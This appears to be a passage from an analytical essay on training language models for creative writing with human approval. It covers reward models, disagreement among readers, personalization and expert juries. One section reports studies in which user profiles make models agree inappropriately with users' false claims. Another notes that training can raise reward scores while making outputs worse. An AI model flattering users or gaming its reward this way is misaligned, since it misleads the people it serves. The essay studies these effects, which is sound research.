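*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers the possibility that annotators working for AI developers sometimes have no real opinion, or make one up on the spot. It proposes a check that doesn't require anyone to judge the same thing twice. Researchers compare how much an annotator's ratings vary among prompts on one harmful theme with how much they vary among randomly chosen prompts. If the ratings vary as much within the theme as among the random prompts, the annotator may not have a stable view of the theme. The check would be harder to apply to fiction, because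 a reader could have good reasons to love one ghost story and hate another.

The students who compared machine-written stories may have had real differences in taste. The researchers think so, after looking at how long the students took, whether leaving out any one student changed the results, and what the students wrote about their choices. These checks can rule out careless work, but a careful reader may still choose differently a week later. People who rated abstract paintings were consistent enough to show that low agreement can come from private taste, and readers may be equally consistent. Developers could test this by showing some annotators new pairs of stories that differ in the same ways as earlier pairs, such as a ghost story and a domestic one, and checking whether each annotator makes the same kind of choice again.

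## What happens when creative writing is scored and trained on human approval

A reward model for stories can predict people's approval badly, or predict it well and still make a language model's stories worse when used in training. Researchers have mostly studied prediction, which requires only a collection of stories and votes. Studying the effects of training requires training a model and finding people to read what it writes.

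### Votes on a story forum

Much of the data comes from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where one person posts an idea, others reply with stories, and readers vote. Spangher and colleagues took 96,080 of these stories, half scoring at least 10 and half scoring lower. The scores total at least 5.7 million, or about 60 per story, so a few very popular stories must account for many of the votes.

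The researchers compared three ways of predicting whether a story belonged to the high-scoring or low-scoring half. First, programs measured features such as paragraphing and how quickly the action builds. Second, a language model also scored each story on written criteria, such as whether its rhythm holds when read aloud. Third, the researchers trained a model directly on the stories and votes, so that it could pick up preferences nobody had put into words. They measured success by the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring story above a random low-scoring one, which is .50 for guessing.

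The table shows the results for the forum and three other sources of fiction. RoyalRoad is a website for serial novels, Kindle Scout was a programme that published novels nominated by readers, and the Wigleaf Top 50 is a yearly list of very short stories. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the trained model's improvement over guessing the programs and criteria achieved.

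| Outcome | Who decided | Programs | Programs and criteria | Trained model | Share captured by programs and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on r/WritingPrompts | Forum readers | .61 | .67 | .79 | 57% |
| Followers on RoyalRoad | Site users | .61 | .63 | .70 | 66% |
| Acceptance by Kindle Scout | Publisher | .61 | .74 | .79 | 84% |
| Place in the Wigleaf Top 50 | Guest editor | .57 | .61 | .59 | All |

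Across 28 tasks in seven fields, Spangher and colleagues found that criteria tended to miss more when more people were involved in each decision, with a correlation of .46. They link this to the idea that large groups develop norms that members learn by taking part and cannot easily state.

For fiction, the contrast between crowds and editors is less certain than it looks in the table. The Wigleaf stories that missed the Top 50 had already made that year's longlist, so an editor had liked them too, and none of the models could distinguish them well from the Top 50. The trained model also had only about 1,250 Wigleaf stories to learn from. On Kindle Scout, the trained model's true score could be anywhere from about .63 to .94.

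Creative writing is among the fields where criteria miss most, partly because one task has little to do with taste. The task is to predict which posts moderators removed from four forums, three of them mainly for discussing books or television. The trained model did this far better than the criteria (.89 against .61), but a moderator who deletes a post for breaking the rules is not judging whether it is well written.

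The forum votes are better evidence, because Spangher and colleagues tried hard to close the gap. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from .607 to .665, and they estimated that adding more would take it no higher than .668. But the trained model also benefited from things other than the writing. Writers of popular stories more often add a note after posting, and the researchers did not remove all of these notes. They also had no record of who wrote each story, so they could not rule out that the model had learned to recognise well-known authors.

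Correcting for every misleading feature identified lowered the trained model's score from .79 to about .74. With the corrected score, programs and criteria capture about 70 per cent of what the model can predict, rather than 57 per cent. The correction may remove too much, because it takes out the effect of length even where the longer story is better.

Some prompts also attract more readers than others, which could give all their stories more votes, so the researchers compared stories written for the same prompt. The story ranked first by the trained model was a high-scoring one about 6 percentage points more often than the story ranked first by the criteria, with a margin of error from 1 to 11 points. Readers' shared taste therefore seems to include something the criteria miss, but it makes only a modest difference to which story comes first.

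All these percentages concern only the part of shared taste that the trained model can predict. Private taste is part of the error term, along with noise. A criterion could describe exactly what Ruth loves in a ghost story and still add nothing to the score if as many readers dislike that quality as like it.

### Cleaning up the votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories from the same forum to test reward models on choosing between them. They kept stories with at least 10 votes and left out pairs whose vote totals were within 25 per cent of each other. They also required the more popular story to be the newer one, so it did not win by having more time to collect votes.

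The winning story was longer in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs. Fein and colleagues discarded pairs until the winner was shorter as often as it was longer, so that a reward model could not succeed just by choosing the longer story. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

Reward models trained on these pairs chose the more popular story 78 per cent of the time. The best language model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73 per cent, and small open models scored between 56 and 60. Having a reward model write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent.

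Cleaning the data mattered more than the amount of it. A small reward model trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at 65 per cent, despite having many times more examples. Another, trained without the correction for length, reached 70 per cent and scored the longer story much higher in most pairs. This is direct evidence that a reward model trained on raw approval learns readers' preference for longer stories. It doesn't show whether that preference is a weakness, since better writers on the forum may also write more.

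To see what readers liked, Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories. Winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, but bad grammar did not usually distinguish them from the winners. Readers on other forums might prefer other things, and the researchers acknowledge that their data reflect the consensus of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male and educated.

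The result for each pair comes from two separate vote totals, so no reader had to compare the two stories, and earlier votes may have influenced later ones. Dropping the near-ties removes many, but not all, of the pairs on which readers were divided. If one story has three hundred votes and the other has one hundred, most people may have preferred the first, or it may have attracted a larger group of enthusiasts.

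A reward model that picks the story the crowd prefers in 78 per cent of pairs will predict a single reader's choices less well. By the earlier rough estimate, the average taste of all readers correlates with one reader's stable taste in stories at .59 to .68. If the model's errors are unrelated to that reader's private taste, and appeal follows a bell curve, the model would pick the story that reader prefers in about 65 to 68 per cent of pairs. This estimate is probably too high, because Fein and colleagues had removed the closest pairs.

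Newer work still tests reward models against the same votes. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models with people's written critiques and tests them on the 2,480 pairs from the forum and 1,959 pairs from another collection of writing. Critiques can record reasons that a choice between two texts leaves out, but the test counts only how often the model picks the preferred text. A model that could also explain why many readers disliked the winner would not score any higher.

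### The verdicts of trained annotators

Eleven trained annotators labelled the pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, the benchmark on which standard reward models did little better than guessing. Three annotators labelled each pair. The researchers also tested 14 general language models as judges, which averaged 53.9 per cent. The abstract gives 81.8 per cent as the score for reasoning reward models in general, but only one of them reached that score in English, and the same model scored 73.3 per cent in Chinese.

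The January 2026 revision still contains the two nearly identical rows of English scores. Leaving one out raises the average for standard reward models only from 52.7 to 53.5 per cent, so the likely copying error makes little difference. One model scored well above that average, at 62.6 per cent on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be luck.

The researchers also report that accuracy varies widely between genres, and conclude that the models rely on fragile rules of thumb instead of a general sense of good writing. Their most striking example is a reward model that scored 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs of poems and that this model got 2 right. Someone guessing would do that badly about 3 per cent of the time, and the table for standard reward models has 64 genre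 scores, so one or two results like this are to be expected by chance.

How well any model can predict annotators' verdicts depends on how much those verdicts reflect a shared taste. Suppose the annotators agreed about as much as two film viewers, with a correlation of .26. The average of three people's ratings would have a reliability of .51, and even a perfect measure of shared taste would match their verdict on only about 75 per cent of random pairs. With 60 raters, it would match on about 93 per cent. A model's score against a panel of three therefore can't be compared directly with a score against a forum.

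These annotators probably agreed more than film viewers do, because they had trained together and the researchers discarded pairs whose scores were too close. But keeping only pairs on which two out of three annotators agree is a weak filter. If each person has to pick one of two texts, at least two will always agree, so the rule removes a pair only when somebody gives both texts the same score. The label also doesn't show whether the third annotator disagreed.

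Length may also have helped models identify the preferred texts, although the researchers describe the texts as matched for length. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, and a model could use that difference without measuring style at all.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on 263 of these pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The table also shows the results when the models were given a rubric, and how often a model reversed its choice when the texts changed places. The last column, calculated from the others, estimates how often a model matched the annotators when it chose the same text both times. This estimate ignores ties and failures to answer.

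| Model | Matched annotators | With a rubric | Reversed its choice | Matched when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 62% | 61% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 58% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 57% | 46% | 55% |
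| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 51% | 79% | 55% |

These models fail for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its choice in most pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, which is a kind of noise, since the texts had not changed. When it was consistent, it matched the annotators fairly well, though those may have been the easiest pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent model but matched the annotators only slightly more often than chance. Averaging its verdicts over both orders wouldn't help much, because its consistent preferences differ from the annotators'.

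The rubric helped only GPT-5.2. This is weak support for the finding that criteria miss part of what readers share, because the models might have applied the rubric badly, or a different rubric might have worked better. Newer models would probably do better, although greater general ability did not guarantee a higher score here.

### When the stories come from a language model

Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on forum votes also worked on machine-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Forty-six crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared them, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers preferred the higher-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring one 41 per cent of the time.

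The researchers' claim that this confirms their reward models "consistently align with human preferences" seems too strong. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, so even a mediocre judge should easily tell them apart. A preference of 57 to 41 implies a correlation of only about .06 between the reward model's scores and one crowd worker's verdicts. The model would correctly predict that person's choice between two randomly picked stories about 52 per cent of the time.

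Several explanations are possible. Stories that one model writes for one prompt may differ much less in appeal than stories by hundreds of people on a forum. Crowd workers may like different things from Reddit users. Or the reward model may have learned to recognise faults that human beginners make and language models don't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had matched the forum's votes 73 per cent of the time, did no better than chance on the machine-written stories, so the problem isn't limited to one reward model.

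The result may also say more about the readers than about the reward model. Kappa for the writing quality of human and AI passages was .41 among readers with MFA training and .08 among other readers. When votes divide about evenly overall, the best possible prediction of a single reader's choice has a limit:

highest possible accuracy = (1 + √kappa) / 2

This gives 82 per cent for the trained writers and 64 per cent for the other readers, even for a reward model that always picked the text the majority would choose. If the crowd workers agreed as little as those other readers did, 57 per cent would be a better result than it looks.

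With at least ten people judging each pair, Fein and colleagues could have found out how much of the error came from the reward model. If the vote on every pair was close to 57 against 41, the reward model picked the majority's favourite every time, and the error came from disagreement among readers. If readers were almost unanimous about each pair, the reward model was right about only some pairs and failed to predict a strong shared taste on the rest. Both cases give the same average, but a better reward model would help only in the second.

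Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* did preserve such disagreement, by collecting 25 ratings of each machine-written answer.

The table shows how studies of creative text obtained their labels. The more disagreement a study filtered out, the less its accuracy figures apply to individual readers.

| Study | Who judged | People per item or pair | What happened to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
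| Spangher and colleagues, forum stories | Reddit users | About 60 votes on average | A score threshold replaced it |
| Fein and colleagues, forum stories | Reddit users | At least 10 votes per story | Near-ties left out |
| Fein and colleagues, machine stories | Crowd workers | 10–13 | Averaged over all pairs |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Trained annotators | 3 | Close pairs left out, then a majority label |
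| Jiang and colleagues | Annotators | 25 | Kept |

### Choosing the highest-scoring draft

Selecting the best of 64 stories is the simplest way to improve writing with a reward model, and it doesn't change the language model. The crowd workers' votes suggest that readers gained a little from it. But Fein and colleagues compared the best story with the worst, while a developer would want to know how much better it is than an average one. By the same bell-curve reasoning, readers would prefer the best of 64 to an average story only about 54 per cent of the time.

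Spangher and colleagues also tested selection on machine-written stories. For each prompt, they collected 18 drafts from three language models, along with stories written by people. They used six kinds of instruction, from casual to literary, partly to make the drafts vary more in quality. They then ranked every story twice, once using the criteria and once using the model trained on votes.

The story rated highest on the criteria ranked, on average, above about 60 per cent of the stories according to the trained model, barely better than the 50 per cent expected of a random pick. The story rated highest by the trained model ranked above about 70 per cent on the criteria. Selecting by the criteria may therefore lose much of what the trained model has learned, but selecting by the model still yields a story that satisfies many of the criteria.

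For a prompt about a necromancer, the highest-scoring story under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a strong payoff. Under the trained model, a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice scored highest. Each story ranked about tenth out of 22 under the other method. Across 7,236 machine-written stories, the criteria gave more weight to escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the trained model gave more to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

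Nobody asked readers which of these stories they preferred, so we can't conclude that rubrics produce formulaic stories or that learning from votes preserves subtlety. The trained model learned from human-written stories, and Fein and colleagues' experiment suggests that such learning may transfer poorly to machine-written ones. The model's preference for ambiguity could match that of readers, or it could be an error in scoring unfamiliar prose.

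### What training could do to variety

Selection leaves the language model as it was, so the next batch of drafts will be as varied as the last. Training changes which stories the model is likely to write. With the usual penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, training that fully succeeds makes the new probability of each story proportional to

old probability × exp(score / penalty weight)

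Suppose a model starts by writing ghost stories and stories about divorce equally often, and all stories of the same kind get the same score. The table shows how often the model would write ghost stories after training, assuming a Bradley-Terry reward model has learned the readers' votes correctly.

| Readers' votes for the ghost story | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.2 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
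|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With a weight of 1, the model's stories split in the same proportion as the votes. With lower weights, training exaggerates the majority's share. At a weight of 0.1, a model that began by writing both kinds of story equally often would write a divorce story only 2 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of readers prefer one. This can happen even if the reward model is faultless and every vote reflects a stable preference.

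The calculation describes the method's target, which training may not reach, in part because developers often stop early. Methods that rescale the scores would behave differently and could amplify even a 51 per cent majority much more. The effect also depends on the request. A reader who asks for a story about divorce will still get one, but the style of such stories may have become more uniform, since the same calculation applies to two styles of divorce story.

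Studies of existing models can't show whether this has happened. Training on approval might have caused some of the sameness that Jiang and colleagues found, even between different models. But the models may also have been trained on much of the same text. Most of them used a river as a metaphor for time, which was a cliché long before reward models existed.

Zhang and colleagues got traditional answers from a model much more often just by asking it for diverse values, which suggests that a model can produce more variety than its usual answers show. If the same is true of fiction, readers might recover some of the missing variety by asking for it. That would not help readers who don't know what to ask for, such as someone who has never read a ghost story but would love one.

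Human approval doesn't necessarily favour sameness. *Beyond Correctness* reports that preferred texts varied more in length than rejected ones in both languages, and interprets this as a sign that good writing takes many forms while weak writing follows templates. Length is a crude measure of variety, but the finding makes it less likely that annotators just rewarded one familiar kind of text. Training could still narrow the range of writing a model produces, because it pushes the model towards whatever scores highest rather than towards the full range of texts people approved of.

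There is better evidence that training can make work worse while raising its scores, as Wang and colleagues found in image generation. A story model could similarly go wrong by adding more and more twists if its reward model had learned from a forum that twists are popular. But the image study shows what happens when training exploits a reward model's errors, and it leaves open whether the people whose choices trained that model would have liked the pictures.

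None of the experiments described here compares both the quality and the variety of stories from two models that are identical except that one was trained on pooled human approval. Researchers could do this by generating many stories from each model for the same prompts and asking several new readers to judge every story. They would need to report each reader's favourite and its rating, as well as the average rating. If training raised the average rating but lowered the ratings readers gave their own favourites, the typical story would have improved, but individual readers would be less likely to find one they loved.

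## Ways to reward aesthetic work other than by one pooled score

Instead of giving every story one score for all readers, developers can learn each reader's taste, reward a selection of stories together, rely on experts, or leave some decisions to the user. Which works best depends largely on how much of people's stable taste is private, and each has drawbacks that a pooled score avoids.

### Personal reward models

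A personal reward model predicts what one user will like. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes a simple version for images, which weights five existing scores, such as one for colour, to best fit the user's past choices. The method in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead infers a user's criteria, in words, from a few images the user chose or rejected, so it needs no new training for each user.

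Suppose a model predicts shared taste perfectly and also predicts a fraction *q* of the variance in a reader's private taste. Then

correlation with her stable taste = √(1 − beholder index + *q* × beholder index)

When *q* is 0, this is the most that pooled approval can achieve. If the model learned a fifth of each viewer's private taste, it would pick the abstract painting the viewer prefers in 72 per cent of pairs instead of 67. For men's faces, where more taste is shared, the figure would rise only from 79 to 82 per cent. Accurate personal information helps at any level of shared taste, but it helps more when people share less of their taste.

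The best evidence on writing comes from *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), in which 60 paid readers each chose the passage they preferred in 100 pairs. The short passages came from old and modern fiction, poetry, forum stories and machine-written text. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed little (average kappa .14). A model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted 75.8 per cent of that reader's remaining choices, and training on only 15 choices gave about 70 per cent. A pooled model predicted 67.7 per cent of majority votes, about as well as a language model given none of the votes.

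The personal figure is too high because the researchers tested the model after each of ten rounds of training, using only ten pairs per test, and reported the best result. If the model had guessed at random in ten independent rounds, its best score would average 74 per cent. Successive rounds produce similar models, so the true inflation is smaller, but it could still account for much of the model's lead. Logistic regression, which involved no such selection, scored lower. The pooled model's tests had about 200 pairs each, so luck affected its score less, and it predicted a majority vote instead of one reader's choices.

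A fairer comparison would test both models on the same reader's choices. With a kappa of .14, a single score for everyone could predict at most about 69 per cent of those choices. A personal model that did better on new pairs would therefore have learned some private taste.

In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) compared a model that learns each user's taste in images with pooled models. They collected 70,000 ratings of about 5,000 AI-generated images and tested their model on 27 new users, giving it 15 ratings from each. It correctly predicted which of two images a user rated higher in 66.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 64.3 per cent for the best pooled model. Some of this small lead may not come from personalization, since the new model had trained on other people's ratings of similar images and the pooled models had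 not.

Pairs that two users ranked in opposite orders give a cleaner test. A pooled score must be right for one user and wrong for the other, so it gets half of these predictions right. The personal model got 55.2 per cent right for new users and 61.4 per cent for users whose other ratings it had trained on. It had therefore learned some private taste, but it learned little about new users from 15 ratings.

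Maerten and colleagues also used the model to tune images to the tastes of six of its users, who then compared images without knowing how each had been made. The published scores imply that a user would prefer an image tuned to her own taste over an untouched one 57 per cent of the time, and over one tuned to another user's taste 54 per cent of the time. Images tuned with the best pooled model would beat untouched ones only 42 per cent of the time. This low figure is probably due to a fault in the pooled model rather than to pooling itself, because images tuned to other users' tastes also beat the untouched ones.

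Larger models aren't reliably better at predicting personal taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters outscored a version with 20 billion. However, *PersRM-R1* (2025) found that larger general-purpose models did better when given samples of a person's writing.

### Letting users state their criteria

Users could also tell the reward model what they want. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 comparisons of chatbot answers to creative and everyday requests. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92 per cent of them. Seven pooled reward models predicted users' choices only 60 to 69 per cent of the time.

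The researchers had GPT-4o write reasons for preferring each answer, and the reasons for the chosen answers were not noticeably different in kind from those for the rejected ones. They went a little too far in concluding that people have no unified preference on subjective requests. One person may want detail in one answer and brevity in another, and the study did not compare several users' choices on the same pair. The pooled models also did better than guessing, so people must share some preferences.

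Jia and colleagues then trained reward models that take criteria as part of their input. The better ones picked the answer that fitted the criteria about 95 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o had seen both answers when it wrote the criteria, so this measures how well a model applies a stated preference, not how well it predicts a real user's choice. The choice of criterion can still make a large difference. When the researchers ranked 12 language models by concision instead of depth, the order almost reversed.

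A developer would still need to get useful criteria from readers. Chung and colleagues asked readers about their favourite genres, reasons for reading and the qualities they valued, but the answers were little help in predicting which passages those readers chose. Criteria for a particular story, such as "frightening, with no explanation at the end", may work better than a general questionnaire.

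### Whether a personal score is easier to flatter

If only Ruth's approval counts, a model can earn more reward by exploiting weaknesses peculiar to her, which a pooled score would average out. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on messages from invented users who made false, disputed or unverifiable claims. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with a range of 0.3 to 21.4 points. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

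Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar effect with profiles drawn from 38 real people's conversations. The profiles made three of five models more likely to approve of users' behaviour when giving personal advice. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly, which suggests that personal information doesn't have to produce flattery.

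Both studies gave an already trained model information about a user. Neither trained a model on a single user's approval, which might have a stronger effect. Pooled approval also has this problem, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak bias toward agreeable answers in three collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

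Giving Ruth a ghost story because she loves ghost stories is not flattery. The risk of flattery is greater when she asks what is wrong with her own story, because praise would please her more than an honest answer. A developer could reduce that risk by learning her taste only from her choices between other people's stories, and by not using her profile when she asks for criticism.

Personal models also need enough data from each user. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 people playing through AI-generated branching stories, an average of only about five choices per person.

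### Rewards for groups and sets of stories

With so few choices per person, it may be easier to learn what kinds of readers there are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of reward functions that together reproduce how votes divide. For the three stories, one function could rank the ghost story X first, the dog story Z second and the divorce story Y third, and another could reverse this order.

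The votes alone wouldn't identify these two functions. If half the readers hold one ranking and half hold its reverse, every pair splits evenly, whatever the ranking is. The same votes could therefore come from a group in which half the readers like Z best. To rule this out, a developer has to know which votes came from the same person, or collect ratings.

Another approach predicts how an item's ratings will be distributed. For X, the prediction should have one peak near 9 and another near 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its model predicts several peaks more often for answers that people disagree about. But *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models predicted the amount of disagreement from the item itself only moderately well, and often underestimated how strongly opposed people's reactions were.

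Learning the spread from pairwise choices is harder still, because different spreads can produce the same votes. For example, a gap of 1 point between two stories, with a typical spread of 4, produces the same votes as a gap of half a point with a spread of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough labels of each response's quality, which somebody has to supply.

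A predicted spread of ratings still has to be turned into a reward. Ranking by the average puts Z first, while ranking by the share of readers who would give at least 8 points puts X and Y first. Disagreement itself should not be rewarded, since a story that half of readers rate 7 and the rest rate 0 is as divisive as X and worse for everyone.

If readers can choose from several stories, a developer can reward the whole set:

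set reward = average, over readers, of each reader's highest rating for any story in the set

| Stories offered | Best rating, readers like Ruth | Best rating, readers like Daniel | Set reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| X and Z | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| X and Y | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| X, Y and Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each story can be rewarded by how much the set's score would fall without it. Removing either the ghost story or the divorce story from the full set would lower the score by 1.5 points, while removing the dog story would not change it. Training would therefore favour the first two, although the dog story has the highest average rating.

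The benefit of a set depends on readers finding the story that suits them. If Ruth had to choose between X and Y before reading either, she would need to pick X more than 57 per cent of the time to do better, on average, than with Z. A title or short summary might be enough for her to do that. Where taste is mostly shared, a set adds little, because most readers would choose the same story from it.

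### Expert juries

Experts are a better source of rewards than the public when the developer wants expert judgment, as with a tool that prepares poems for a literary magazine. They may also be cheaper, because fewer are needed. At the levels of agreement in the haiku study, an average rating would need 19 poets or 66 students to reach a reliability of .90.

But a reliable jury can be a poor guide to what the audience likes. The poets were a poor guide to what the students liked, and film critics were a poor guide to what ordinary viewers liked.

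The choice of jury can determine whether AI appears to write better than people. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists two studies in which ordinary readers preferred AI's writing and two in which literary experts preferred professional writers' work. The studies used different texts and models, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

Marco and colleagues analysed 101 readers' ratings from five datasets and found two main reader profiles. One group, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes and changes of emotion. But the profiles show only how much a feature matters to a reader, not whether she likes it, so someone who loves long sentences and someone who hates them could have the same profile. A developer who trained one reward model for each profile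 could still be averaging opposite tastes.

An expert standard may be easier to write down. Spangher and colleagues found that, across seven fields, written criteria captured the most shared preference where experts had selected the best work and the least where a community had voted. A developer could also choose one expert and preserve her private taste instead of averaging it away. *TIGER* (2026) does this for research ideas, with a separate reward model for each of five researchers. Users of such a model would know whose taste they were getting, but they would all get the same person's.

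### Separating craft from style

People may disagree about which story is best and still agree that a character who dies in one chapter shouldn't be alive in the next without explanation. Developers can apply common standards to problems like this and leave style to the reader.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction between requests. There is no room for personalization in a translation or a question with one correct answer, but there is in a choice between two stories with different tones. The distinction also applies within a single request. If Ruth asks for a 500-word story about a lighthouse keeper, anyone can check the length and the subject, but only she can say how bleak it should be.

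It seems better to make the craft requirements a condition for any reward than to add them to the style score. If both went into one total, a style that Ruth loves could make up for a serious continuity error. With the condition, a story that fails the requirements gets no reward, and the style score is used only to compare stories that pass.

This works when people agree about craft, even if they agree about little else. But some apparent errors are deliberate. A narrator may contradict himself because he is lying, and a strict grammar check would penalize dialect. The requirements therefore need exceptions, which take judgment to apply.

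Spangher and colleagues found that readers also share some taste in fiction that written criteria miss. If a developer rewarded only correct grammar and Ruth's chosen style, the model would lose what most readers recognise as good rhythm or a convincing voice. The developer could use a pooled score to reward these qualities and add a personal score where there is enough data.

### Withholding reward where people disagree

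A developer can also give little or no reward when raters are split, to keep a narrow majority from having a large effect on training. One way is to multiply the reward for winning a comparison by the margin of victory, so that a 51–49 vote counts for a fiftieth as much as a unanimous one.

With few raters, it is hard to know which pairs are divisive. If readers as a whole are evenly split on a pair, three of them will all agree a quarter of the time. With ten readers, the chance that at least nine agree is only 2 per cent.

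Withholding reward can also favour safe stories. Suppose everyone rates a fourth story, W, at 3 points. Everyone prefers Z to W, so that pair counts, but readers split evenly between X and W, and between Y and W, so those pairs don't. The reward model learns that Z is better than W but nothing in favour of X or Y, although each would get a 9 from half of all readers. Training would then push the language model towards stories like Z.

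Reward models may also become worse at judging divisive work. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' scores matched human ratings much less well when annotators disagreed. They hypothesize that this is because the models train mainly on cases where people agree. But disagreement also makes an average rating less reliable, which would lower the match regardless of how the models were trained.

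Withholding reward makes most sense when taste is largely shared and a split vote means two items are nearly equal. If splits come from private taste, the votes contain information that a personal or set reward could use.

### Choosing a reward for a new task

Before choosing a reward, a developer should find out why people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated judgments can help tell whether people disagree because an item is ambiguous or because of stable differences between people, differences between groups or changes of context.

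Suppose a developer wants to train one model to restore old photographs and another to write story openings. For each task, 40 people from the intended audience rate 60 outputs from 1 to 10, then rate them again a week later without seeing their first ratings. The outputs should come from the model the developer plans to train, because a more varied collection could exaggerate how much taste people share. Each task needs 4,800 ratings, which take 40 hours in total at half a minute each.

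The developer first subtracts each person's average rating, to remove differences in generosity. If people spread their ratings about equally, then

shared taste = agreement × total variance

private taste = (self-consistency − agreement) × total variance

noise = (1 − self-consistency) × total variance

The results in the table are invented. Assuming bell curves, the last two rows show how much more a person would like the most popular of ten outputs than a typical output, and how much more she would like her own favourite of the ten.

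| | Restored photographs | Story openings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | .50 | .16 |
| Self-consistency | .60 | .64 |
| Total variance | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Shared taste | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Private taste | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Beholder index | .17 | .75 |
| Raters needed for a reliability of .90 | 9 | 48 |
| Benefit of the most popular output | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Benefit of a person's own favourite | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |

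For the photographs, even perfect knowledge of each user's taste would add less than 0.2 points, so a pooled score is the sensible choice. For the story openings, it would add almost a full point, and a personal model that learned only a fifth of private taste would add about 0.3. That gain may be worthwhile if users return often enough to train the model. If most people use the system once, offering several different openings would be better.

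The second round of ratings can reverse the decision. If self-consistency for the openings had been .20 instead of .64, private taste would have been only 0.1 and the beholder index .20. Agreement would still be .16, but most of the disagreement would be noise, so the right response would be to pool more people's ratings.

If shared and private taste are both close to zero, people hardly care which output they get, and no reward based on their preferences will achieve much until the model produces more varied work. The developer should also check whether the raters fall into groups, and whether they agree more about craft than about overall liking. Sixty outputs give only a rough estimate of shared taste, so the results are worth recalculating with different random selections of outputs and raters. If different selections favor different rewards, the developer needs more outputs before deciding.

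For full stories, new stories of the same kinds can replace repeats. Because training changes what the model writes, the developer should rerun the test during training.
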